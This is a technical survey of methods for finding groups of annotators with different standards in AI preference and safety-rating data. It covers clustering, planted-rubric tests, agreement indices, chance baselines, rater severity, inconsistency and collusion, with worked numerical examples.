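In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) interpreted the groups last. They first trained neural networks to predict each rater's label for a text from only the text and the rater's ID. Inside each network, a list of numbers represents how one rater responds to one text. In their best-performing setup, they compressed each list to two numbers and ran k-means, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score.

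The clusters contain judgements, and one rater's judgements can fall into several clusters, so a cluster isn't a rater group in the usual sense. This flexibility partly addresses Parappan and Henao's objection that the method assumes raters share a perspective in all cases.

Vitsakis and colleagues used two political datasets. In MBIC, 784 people judged whether sentences from news articles were biased, and in GWSD, 398 people said whether they agreed with statements about global warming. The researchers kept the raters' politics and education out of the training data, then checked whether each cluster's mix of raters differed from the mix in the whole dataset by more than 10%. In the best setup, 7 of the 19 MBIC clusters differed in politics and 4 in education. For GWSD, about 6 of the 15 clusters differed in politics and 3 in education.

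Because the network was never given these traits, it couldn't have sorted people by them directly. But small clusters can have an unusual mix by chance, especially if a few people supply most of the judgements. Another clustering algorithm divided the MBIC judgements into 862 clusters, and every one passed the check for both politics and education. The researchers also chose their best setup partly by its results on this check, and they report no figure for random clusters of the same size. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the seven politically distinctive clusters reflect a shared view.

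The researchers acknowledge that the rater IDs may have given the network an easier pattern to learn than the raters' behaviour. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that individual raters can be recognised from their annotations. A classifier identified the rater 57.3% of the time from the numerical representation of one annotation, and 96.4% of the time from the average representation of fifty annotations by the same rater. Averaging helps because it cancels much of the content of the items, but what remains could include a rater's habits of phrasing as well as her criteria.

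Vitsakis and colleagues named their clusters by reading examples. Republicans and people with higher degrees were over-represented in one GWSD cluster. Its judgements included agreement that oil sands cause just 0.001% of greenhouse emissions and disagreement that eco-towns could be an inspiring model for low-carbon living. The researchers thought the cluster reflected a well-informed audience, partly because of its agreement with technical statements. The label "sceptical of climate policy" would fit these two judgements at least as well.

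### Can a plausible name be wrong?

A language model might supply a plausible name for any group it is asked to name. Sorensen and colleagues told their encoder that it was "okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". They describe the profiles it wrote as guesses and note that several different values could explain the same ratings. On DICES, accuracy was 71.5% and 69.9% with profiles written by the two smaller encoders, compared with 71.8% with no profile.

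The objection is right that plausibility is poor evidence. But a name can be tested: it should predict the group's ratings on new items better than rival names do. For a name *v* and a rival *v*′, a researcher can calculate the average advantage over *n* new ratings:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ [ln P(*x*ⱼ | *v*) − ln P(*x*ⱼ | *v*′)].

Suppose the A raters could be rewarding either accuracy or length, and each name assigns a 90% probability to the score it predicts. Both names predict a 5 for long, accurate answers, so *D* is 0 however many of these the researcher collects. Only "accuracy" predicts a 5 for a short, accurate answer. Each 5 on such an answer favours accuracy by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1. A few items chosen because the names predict different scores can therefore be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones.

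The rival descriptions should include "strict" or "lenient", since the groups may differ only in severity. They should also include the description proposed for the other group, because a description that predicts both groups' ratings equally well doesn't explain why they disagree.

The evidence for a group's name also has to come from judgements other than those used to assign the group. When Parappan and Henao test their model, they assign each judgement to a group using the rater's reason for that same judgement. A reason such as "this would be cruel" partly reveals the judgement, so accurate predictions in this test are weaker evidence for the group's name.

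The group results in the table have a similar problem. Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder on the descriptions of the groups. Because there were only two descriptions, the decoder could have learned which ratings go with each one without using its meaning. The labels "group 1" and "group 2" might have worked almost as well. A decoder that had never seen those groups would test the descriptions better.

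Two of their other results suggest that the words do matter. In one test, a language model had to match two profiles to two sets of predictions, and it was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the researchers had picked profiles whose predictions differed sharply, and the test did not measure whether the raters hold those values. ValuePrism provides better evidence, because the value behind each set of judgements is known. The decoder was right 80.1% of the time when given the actual value, 77.3% with the best encoder's guess, and 59.2% with neither.

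Researchers can use prediction to choose only among criteria that somebody has already proposed, and the same limit applies to models that express each rater's policy as explicit rules. Prediction also depends on the available items. If every accurate answer in a dataset is long, researchers would have to write some short, accurate ones and ask the same raters to score them to tell whether a group rewards accuracy or length.

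## How are recovered groups checked against known rubrics?

A researcher who recovers two groups from ordinary ratings and calls them "accuracy" and "friendliness" has no record of the raters' actual standards to check them against. A stricter test uses raters whose standards she already knows. She writes two or more rubrics, called *planted rubrics*, assigns one to each rater and collects their scores. She then runs the method on the scores alone and compares the resulting groups with the assignments. Welinder and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2010, when they told some raters to sort imaginary creatures by height and others by colour.

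The planted groups should differ systematically only in their rubrics. If all the accuracy raters were copies of one language model and all the friendliness raters copies of another, a method could appear to recover the rubrics when it had only detected other differences between the models. Likewise, if every accuracy rater were strict and every friendliness rater lenient, a method that detected only strictness would get a perfect score.

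*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) partly guards against this. Its raters are language models playing personas. Each persona describes how a person thinks about a subject, what they value and how they read the disputed terms in a policy. Personas in the same group share an interpretation of the policy but can differ in role, vocabulary and specific concerns, so a method that groups raters by style would tend to mix the planted groups.

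### Scoring the match

To compare two groupings, researchers usually count pairs of raters. Zirkind and Diehl (2026), in *Associativity—Peakiness Metric for Contingency Tables*, define the Rand score as

*R* = (*a* + *b*) / *N*,

where *a* is the number of pairs that both groupings put together, *b* is the number that both keep apart, and *N* is the total number of pairs.

The six raters of the chatbot's answers form 15 pairs. The true groups are {A1, A2, A3} and {B1, B2, B3}, but suppose k-means on the raw scores returns {A1, A2} and {A3, B1, B2, B3}. The two groupings agree on 10 pairs. They both put A1 with A2 and the three B raters with each other (four pairs), and they both separate A1 and A2 from each of the B raters (six pairs). The Rand score is therefore 10/15, or 0.67.

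That sounds fairly good, but a random grouping would also match on many pairs. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this:

ARI = (*R* − *E*) / (max *R* − *E*),

where *E* is the average Rand score of random groupings and max *R* is 1. The true grouping puts 6 pairs together and the recovered one puts 7 together. If we shuffled the raters but kept the group sizes, we would expect both groupings to put 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs together and keep 9 × 8 / 15 = 4.8 pairs apart, for a total of 7.6. The index is (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6), or 0.32. The correct split matches on all 15 pairs and has an index of 1. Random groupings average 0, and a grouping that does worse than chance has a negative index.

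K-means with three groups put the two severe raters, A3 and B3, together and had a high silhouette score of 0.89. This grouping agrees with the true one on 10 of the 15 pairs of raters, but groups of these sizes would agree on 8.4 pairs by chance, so the adjusted Rand index is only 0.24.

An index above 0 can easily be luck when there are few raters. If we divided the six raters at random into a group of two and a group of four, the index would be 0.32 in 40% of cases. A random division into two groups of three would be exactly right one time in ten. With twenty raters, ten per rubric, a random division into two groups of ten would be exactly right one time in 92,378.

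### A perfect index and a wrong name

The adjusted Rand index depends only on which raters are grouped together. If a researcher recovers both groups correctly but swaps the names "accuracy" and "friendliness", the index is still 1. It is also 1 if she calls the accuracy group "length" because the accurate answers happen to be the longest. She has to check the names separately against the rubrics she planted.

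*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) tested a method called Inverse Constitutional AI on data with known principles. The method uses a language model to read a preference dataset and write a short list of principles that might explain the choices. To create the test data, the researchers chose five principles from the original paper on Constitutional AI. GPT-4o rewrote each rejected answer to follow one of the five, and the rewritten answer became the preferred one.

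In the main evaluation, a language model used the recovered principles to choose between answers, and the researchers compared its choices with the original ones. This tests whether the recovered principles lead to the same choices, but not whether they include the five planted principles.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that, on three real preference datasets, lists of principles with substantially different content could reproduce the choices about equally well. The same list could also produce different choices depending on how it was applied. A language model applying a list agreed with a simple majority vote of its principles in only 73.4% of cases. Even for a single principle, two different models agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time, while a model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

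A test of naming that uses planted rubrics should compare the recovered words with the planted ones and check that both lead to the same choices on new items.

### One readable model for each rater

Oesterling and colleagues tested whether a method could recover the content of known policies. They fitted a separate readable model, called an *annotator policy model*, to each rater's labels and compared the models, without clustering the raters. This tests how well researchers can describe a rater's criteria, but not whether they can find groups.

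The models use a list of concepts that a text might contain. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o list every word or phrase relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot responses with safety labels. They removed near-duplicates and clustered the rest, and GPT-4o named each cluster. The cluster with "bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts. An embedding model then marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average.

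The concepts are meant to record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so any difference in how raters judge a mention should show up in their models.

The researchers tried two types of model. *Non-negative logistic regression* gives each concept a weight:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ))), with every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0.

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the text contains concept *i* and 0 otherwise, and *b* sets the starting point. In the model fitted to GPT-4o's labels, "weaponry" had the largest weight, 1.33, so its presence multiplied the odds of an "unsafe" label by 3.8. The other type, *disjunctive normal form*, is a list of rules, any one of which makes a text unsafe. GPT-4o's list included "weaponry" alone, and "drug types" combined with "exchange of goods or services".

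Both types treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. This rules out silly explanations, such as a text being unsafe because it doesn't mention food, but it also makes it hard to represent a rater who considers a mention of drugs safer in an educational text. The regression can represent a stricter rater by raising *b*, but a rule list can do so only by changing its rules, so a rater's severity may look like an extra criterion.

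The researchers fitted models to labels from five language models. For BeaverTails, they used only responses in the drugs and weapons category. They also tested the same concepts on another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. The table shows the percentage of labels that each fitted model predicted correctly on new responses.

| Rater | BeaverTails, weights | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, weights | WildGuardMix, rules |
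|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82 | 83 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 81 | 74 | 77 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76 | 73 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81 | 80 | 77 | 77 |
| The dataset's own labels | 90 | 91 | 76 | 77 |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of more than 80% for language-model raters, but the average in every column is between 77% and 79%. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists missed 38% to 52% of the responses that these raters called unsafe.

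These errors matter because any two raters gave conflicting labels to only 10% to 20% of BeaverTails responses, while the fitted models got 17% to 29% of the labels wrong. Some of the errors probably affect every rater's model in the same way and so cancel out in a comparison. Still, a small difference between two models could easily come from the fitting rather than from the raters.

### Alice and Bob

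For the planted test, Oesterling and colleagues created two simulated raters by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. "Alice" treated weapons as safe, and "Bob" treated drugs as safe. The researchers fitted a model to each rater's labels and listed the concepts that appeared in only one model. The concepts unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons.

The method therefore recovered the content of the planted difference, which an adjusted Rand index can't measure. But this was an easy case, because Alice and Bob disagreed about whole topics, the concept list already covered both topics, and the researchers knew which labels came from which rater. To test grouping, they would have needed many raters of each kind and a method that had to sort them into groups.

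In a further test, the researchers took a response that a rater had called unsafe and identified the concepts that led the model fitted to that rater to predict the same label. GPT-4o then made a small edit intended to change the model's prediction to "safe", and the rater judged the edited version. If the rater's label changed too, the model had probably identified something that affected it. The fitted models matched the raters on most of the edited responses. Rule lists did better for the GPT raters, and weights did better for the Qwen raters.

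Testing on edited text gives better evidence than measuring accuracy on unedited text, where a concept can predict a label without affecting it. However, some edits changed too much or too little. One edit turned instructions for shipping a bomb to a friend into instructions for shipping a gift, which almost any rater would consider safer. In others, GPT-4o kept the dangerous content and added a note saying it was fictional. Replacing a weapon with a drug would be more informative, because Alice's label should change from safe to unsafe and Bob's from unsafe to safe.

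### Rules for 123 people

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 43,050 labels in DICES, where 123 people had judged 350 conversations. They made a new concept list that included what the user and the chatbot did, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They looked for rules in a person's rule list that were not in the experts'.

This is how they found the raters who had judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply, and the ones who objected when the chatbot changed the subject. They also found raters who called a reply unsafe if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy was unclear, and a follow-up question can keep a harmful conversation going.

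The finding about whole conversations is the most convincing because raters had been told to judge the reply, and a rule based on the user's behaviour seems to conflict with that instruction. But the rule could also reflect something in the reply that the concept list missed, since harmful users may tend to provoke worse replies. The researchers could have estimated how often this happens by asking some people to judge the whole conversation and checking whether the method identified them.

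They also fitted rule lists to the majority label in each demographic group, and one of the rules shows that a readable rule can still explain people's objections poorly. It appeared for college-educated raters but not for those with a high-school education or less. It required false claims, manipulative or coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action, and a chatbot refusing to comply. The rule matched a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which the college-educated raters considered unsafe. It would be hard to guess that objection from the rule, and "refusing to comply" is an odd description of recommending tea.

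To check such rules, the researchers took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe. They calculated the share that the first group's unique rules caught and the shared rules missed. If 24 of 40 such conversations met both conditions, the score would be 0.6. The researchers report that unique rules generally helped explain these disagreements. But the score doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that flagged every conversation could score close to 1.

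These groups came from demographic records, so the study doesn't show whether the 123 raters form groups with distinct safety policies.

### When a method misses the planted types

Planted tests are most useful when they reveal failures. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced a method that summarises each rater's comparisons as a short list of numbers, *z*, which a reward model uses to predict that rater's choices. The researchers tested the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks, with users whose preferences conflicted, and concluded that it could represent the range of preferences from comparisons alone.

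In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the same method on easier and harder datasets. In the easier dataset, simulated users all answered one prompt about pets, and the method clearly separated the two types of user. The harder datasets had varied prompts and two or four types of user, who valued qualities such as helpfulness or honesty. On these datasets, the method put all users in a single cluster.

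The training objective helps to explain why. For each rater, training tries to maximise

average log P(her choices | *z*) − *β* × KL(*q*(*z* | her choices) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards good predictions. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of *z* inferred for this rater, *q*, moves away from a default distribution, *p*, that is the same for everyone. If the reward model can predict most choices from the answers alone, *z* improves the predictions too little to offset the penalty. Training then gives every rater the same distribution and produces an ordinary reward model with one standard for everyone.

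Kim and Kim also devised a check that doesn't need planted rubrics. They reverse all of a rater's choices to create an artificial opposite, then test whether the method assigns different numbers to the rater and the opposite. On the pets data, raters and their opposites got roughly opposite numbers with one language model, Llama 3.2 3B. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they got the same numbers, so the method failed even on this easy dataset. A method that passes a planted test with one language model may therefore fail with another.

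Kim and Kim then added a training rule that pushes the numbers for opposites apart, and they report that this reduced the problem and improved predictions. But passing the reversal check is only a minimum, because a method could distinguish accuracy raters from their opposites, who prefer inaccurate answers, without distinguishing accuracy raters from friendliness raters.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses another cause of failure, too few judgements from each person. Its method alternates between assigning users to groups and training one reward model per group on the members' pooled judgements, so it doesn't need a good model of any individual before it starts grouping. The researchers tested it in four robotics environments with 30 users and 50 judgements per user.

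The researchers knew how much weight each user gave to each criterion, so they could check whether users in the same group had similar weights. This check works even if users differ only by degree, in which case there is no correct grouping to compare against with an adjusted Rand index. For the same reason, a good score on this check wouldn't show that separate groups exist.

### The two instructions behind HH-RLHF

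Some real datasets have a known split because the raters received different instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes one such dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In one task, people asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response, so researchers have to reverse these choices before combining the data.

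This known split divides the comparisons, but not necessarily the raters. Bai and colleagues often invited people to leave the harmful task and do the helpfulness task instead, so the same person could have done both. They also mostly let people interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, so either half could contain its own hidden criteria.

An algorithm could also recover the two tasks almost perfectly by sorting the requests by topic, without learning anything about what the raters rewarded. For example, one task includes requests for help with writing, and the other includes attempts to plan a bank robbery.

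Researchers still use the split because they know which instruction applied to each comparison. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used it to train 54 reward models with single or mixed objectives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward model could detect the mixture without being told about the two instructions. Instead of one score per answer, their *distributional* reward model estimates a range of scores. They then calculated

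*r*² = Var(*μ*) / (Var(*μ*) + average *σ*²),

where *μ* is the average score the model estimates for an answer, *σ*² is the variance of its estimated scores, and Var(*μ*) is the variance of *μ* across answers. A low *r*² means that something other than the answer itself has a large effect on the ratings.

Two accuracy raters and two friendliness raters scored the eight answers. The average scores for the four types of answer are 5, 3, 3 and 1, which have a variance of 2. The scores within each type have variances of 0, 4, 4 and 0, which also average 2, so *r*² is 0.5. If everyone had scored for accuracy without errors, *r*² would be 1.

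Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions of the model on HH-RLHF. One represented the scores for each answer as a bell curve, and the other estimated a probability for each of several score levels.

| Training data | *r*², bell curve | *r*², score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, *r*² was lowest for the mixture. But no single value of *r*² separates pure data from mixed data, since *r*² was 0.53 for harmlessness alone in one version and for the mixture in the other. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset usually has no pure version to compare it with. Random errors also lower *r*². In the eight-answer example, four accuracy raters who each gave the wrong score about 15% of the time would produce the same 0.5 over many ratings.

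The jailbreak results suggest that the model detected more than random error. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range instead of the average, the score-level model ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, down from 32.1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This change would probably have helped less if the wide ranges had been spread randomly over the answers, so the model seems to have given wide ranges to answers that one instruction favoured and the other did not. But it doesn't group raters or name the instructions.

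A better version of the HH-RLHF test would apply both standards to the same answers, so that a method couldn't infer the standard from the topic. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) took pairs of answers from both halves of HH-RLHF and replaced the original labels with choices made by simulated users of different types. It measured whether a model trained on the anonymous choices ranked answers by the users' average reward. Researchers could use the same data to test whether a method recovers the user types.

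In a related comparison with human raters, *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when judging the two separately, but 61.65% when giving a single overall preference. We would expect this difference if raters differ in how they weigh the two qualities, although the separate questions may also have been easier to answer. Most of the disagreement remained even when raters judged a single named criterion.

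### How much harder are human raters?

Most of these tests planted only a few standards, which differed widely from each other. Alice and Bob disagreed about entire topics. The HH-RLHF instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict sharply. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Real raters are more likely to care about both qualities and weigh them somewhat differently.

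Suppose accuracy and friendliness vary independently and by equal amounts. One rater weights accuracy 60% and friendliness 40%, and another does the reverse. If they make no errors, their scores correlate at 0.92. Now suppose both are inconsistent, so that each rater's scores would correlate at only 0.5 with her own scores on a second attempt. The scores of two raters with the same weights would then correlate at about 0.50, and those of two raters with reversed weights at about 0.46. With 100 co-rated items, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, twice the difference between those figures. If each rater had used only one criterion, the correlation would have been 0.50 for two raters using the same criterion and 0 for two using different ones, which are easy to tell apart.

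With enough raters and items, a method might still separate the 60/40 groups, but success with pure criteria doesn't show how many it would need. A more useful planted test would bring the rubrics closer together in stages, add errors, and report when the adjusted Rand index starts to fall.

Language models are also unusually convenient raters. Alice and Bob were the same model with different instructions, so they differed in almost nothing else. People differ in severity, attention, background knowledge and how they read the question, and they may apply a criterion strictly to one item and forget it on the next. Even giving people a rubric is unreliable, as Welinder and colleagues found when some of their colour raters misread the instruction.

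For real respondents, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* recommends forming groups from a few *anchor items*, chosen because people with different interpretations should answer them differently. Researchers then check that members of each group agree on those items, that different groups disagree on them, and that people stay in the same groups when judged on other items. The first two checks add little if the groups were formed from those same anchor items. The third is more informative, but like other stability checks, it can't rule out groups based on severity.

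## When are the groups not real?

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the scores are pure noise, and the groups can look convincing. Suppose she summarises each rater by one number, and the numbers form a single bell curve. If she requests two groups, k-means splits the curve down the middle. The total squared distance between the raters and their group's centre is then about 64% lower than with a single group, even though no gap separates the two halves.

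The number of groups can also change when someone repeats the calculation. On the platform Polis, participants vote on one another's statements, and the software compresses the votes to two dimensions and groups the voters with k-means. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) compares the reported number of groups in 112 conversations with the number from a new calculation. The two numbers matched in only 70 conversations, while the new calculation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. There is no reason to consider either number more correct than the other.

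### Groups that arise by chance

Torgerson and Green could only warn in 1950 that their weak factors might have arisen by chance. A researcher can now estimate what chance would produce by simulating raters who all share one standard:

*x*(*r*, *j*) = *s*(*r*) + *b*(*r*)*q*(*j*) + *e*(*r*, *j*).

Here *s*(*r*) is rater *r*'s average score, *q*(*j*) is how far item *j* lies above or below the average item, *b*(*r*) is how widely the rater spreads her scores, and *e* is random error. The researcher estimates these quantities from the real ratings, generates perhaps 1,000 artificial tables with the same gaps, and clusters each one the same way as the real table. If the real groups fit better than those in at least 95% of the artificial tables, neither chance nor severity is a good explanation for them.

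She has to recluster every artificial table, because k-means searches for the best-fitting split. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) explains that groups assigned by coin flips would be a poor comparison, because they overlap and have nearly the same centre, so almost any k-means result would fit better. In the bell-curve example, k-means leaves 36% of the squared distance, while coin flips leave nearly all of it.

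The artificial ratings also need to be realistic. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) calls an unrealistic comparison a "straw man" that would be easy to reject. SigClust, a common test, simulates data from a single bell curve, clusters them and compares the fit with that of the real data. But ratings from 1 to 5 often pile up at 5, so they can differ from a bell curve even if the raters form no groups. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that outliers and skewed data can produce a significant result in this way, and that a significant result doesn't validate every group.

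Shuffling the real ratings avoids having to simulate them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* describes a test that keeps all the responses to each item but randomly reassigns them among the people who answered it. The researchers measured features of raters' written explanations in two datasets. On average, the rater's identity accounted for 3.9% of the variation in a feature in one dataset and 12.9% in the other, but less than 0.8% in both after shuffling. The raters therefore explained their answers in persistently different ways. However, shuffling scores this way also erases differences in severity, so groups of strict and lenient raters would easily pass the test.

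A researcher who searches through enough groupings will find one that seems to explain a disagreement. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measured polarisation by the size of any second peak in an item's ratings. In DICES, where each conversation had at least 70 raters, they randomly divided each conversation's raters 1,000 times. For every conversation, at least one of the resulting groups fully accounted for the polarisation, since it is easy to find a few raters who agree among so many. To test a named grouping, such as men and women, they therefore compared it with the average of random groups of the same sizes. In two other datasets, with only five or six raters per comment, some polarisation remained however they grouped the raters.

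Another check is to divide the items at random into two halves, cluster the raters separately on each half, and compare the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index. In the eight-answer example, if one half contains answers 1, 3, 5 and 7, clustering on standardised scores separates the accuracy raters from the friendliness raters in both halves, so the index is 1.

Like other stability checks, this one can't rule out severity as the cause of the groups. For example, on raw scores with three groups, A3 and B3 end up together both times. A split can also put answers 1, 2, 7 and 8, on which the two criteria agree, in the same half. Repeating the check with many random splits makes the result depend less on an unlucky split.

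### Strict raters and different items

Standardising scores removes simple differences in severity, but it can mislead if some raters happened to receive better items. Item response models, which psychologists developed for educational tests, can estimate the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. The model is

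log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ,

where *P*ₖ is the probability that a rater gives the score *k*. The quality of the summary is *θ*, and *δ* is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension being rated, such as coherence. The rater's severity is *ρ*, and *τ*ₖ is her own threshold between the scores *k* − 1 and *k*. Suppose *θ* − *δ* − *τ*ₖ is 0.5 and a rater is choosing between two neighbouring scores. She gives the higher one 62% of the time if her severity is 0, but only 38% of the time if it is 1. Widely spaced thresholds keep a rater near the middle of the scale.

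Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The model identified three fairly lenient raters and three fairly severe ones. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also tended to use the middle of the scale. Among the AI systems, one called T5 had the highest raw average. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of those two systems.

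The new ranking is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each system's summaries, because they couldn't estimate a version that included all the systems. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so how they aligned the fits could have affected the ranking. Many of the rater estimates also came from small samples, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

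The model gives each summary a single quality that all raters share, so it can't represent groups of raters with different criteria. But a researcher can subtract its predicted scores from the actual scores and cluster the raters on what is left. If the groups disappear, they probably only separated strict raters from lenient ones.

The correction works only if enough raters score some of the same items. If one set of raters scores only the first half of a collection and another scores only the second half, lower scores in the second half could mean stricter raters or worse items. Clustering can then group raters by the items they were assigned instead of by their criteria. Suppose A1 and B1 score the odd-numbered answers, A2 and B2 score the even-numbered ones, and the researcher fills the gaps with zeros. The squared distance is 32 between A1 and B1 and 104 between A1 and A2. K-means groups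 A1 with B1 because they rated the same answers, even though they use different criteria.

This is a bigger problem when raters choose their own items. On Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, contributors rate notes that others have added to misleading posts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of the notes, and that those notes are not a random sample. A researcher should check whether her groups match the batches or topics that people rated. If they do, she needs some raters from each group to score the same items before she can attribute the difference between the groups to their standards.

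### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters may not have a stable standard to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, sometimes scoring the same answer more than once. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). The rate was 55% for a much larger set of similar pairs reported in an appendix. PluriHarms had no exact repeats but had three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override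 a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

To compare raters across PluriHarms, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an *inconsistency ratio*:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of the same number of her scores drawn at random.

A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores for a random set of prompts. Most raters averaged less than 1. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate clusters of good and bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Any cut-off for removing "bad" raters would therefore be arbitrary.

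Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Raters with ratios below the median rated the prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Inconsistent raters could therefore appear as a "permissive" group.

Filtering out high-inconsistency raters may flip the majority harm label for fewer prompts than the 18.6% Ghafouri and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 labels. The reported figure seems to combine both tests, since the 28 changes total 18.7% of 150. Some borderline labels would also flip if the researchers kept a random half of the raters, so that comparison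 would be needed to see how much inconsistency matters.

A rater can look unstable by this ratio even if she applies her criterion consistently. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from benign to harmful, so a careful rater might give very different scores within one theme. Suppose one rater goes by topic and gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about privacy, which puts her ratio close to 0. Another goes by how much dangerous detail a prompt requests. Her ratio is close to 1 because that detail varies as much within each theme as across the whole set. Each rater might repeat her own scores exactly if she did the task again, but a filter based on the ratio would remove only the second.

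Raters who contradict themselves may still lean consistently in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same side 68% of the time. If the choice was always between two answers, we would expect this rate from people who choose their preferred answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Enough such choices could reveal a criterion, even though any single choice is unreliable.

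When people had originally called an option "slightly better", they made the same choice again in only 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is consistent with chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This reduces noise but could hide a criterion that produces many weak preferences. For clustering, a mixture model with an error rate for each rater is safer than removing inconsistent raters.

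Clusters might also reflect raters' working conditions instead of their usual standards. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could affect what raters reward. Random changes in mood would tend to average out, but a change shared by everyone working under the same conditions would not. For example, if tired raters started to favour reassuring answers, clustering might group people by work shift.

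This is only a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and there is less on raters who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no evidence that such a shift has affected a deployed model. A researcher with timestamps could cluster each rater's early and late judgements separately. If raters changed groups when their working conditions changed, a permanent difference in values would be a less likely explanation for the groups.

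### Raters who collude

A group can also be the result of collusion. Authors might arrange favourable reviews of their own books, or students marking one another's work might agree to give high marks. Colluders' ratings can match perfectly, so they pass a split-half test and seem to share a standard more closely than honest raters do.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied how much someone can learn from ratings if only a share *α* of the raters is reliable. The others can answer at random or collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. If *α* is below one half, the colluders can copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but apply it to different items. For example, they could give the fifth item the scores that reliable raters give the first. The two groups would then be equally coherent, and no one could tell from the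 scores alone which was reliable.

But there can't be many groups that large. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, at most four non-overlapping groups can be that size, and if a fraction *α* are reliable, the limit is 1/*α*. A manager can therefore rate a few items herself and keep the large group that best matches her ratings. The groups must disagree on those items, as they do on answer 3 in the eight-answer example.

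Steinhardt and colleagues had to do this with ratings so sparse that two raters almost never rate the same item. Their algorithm first estimates which items each rater would rate highest. It limits how complex the table of estimates can be, so raters with similar patterns reinforce one another. It then compares each rater's estimated favourites with the manager's own ratings and averages the favourites of the fraction *α* of raters who match best.

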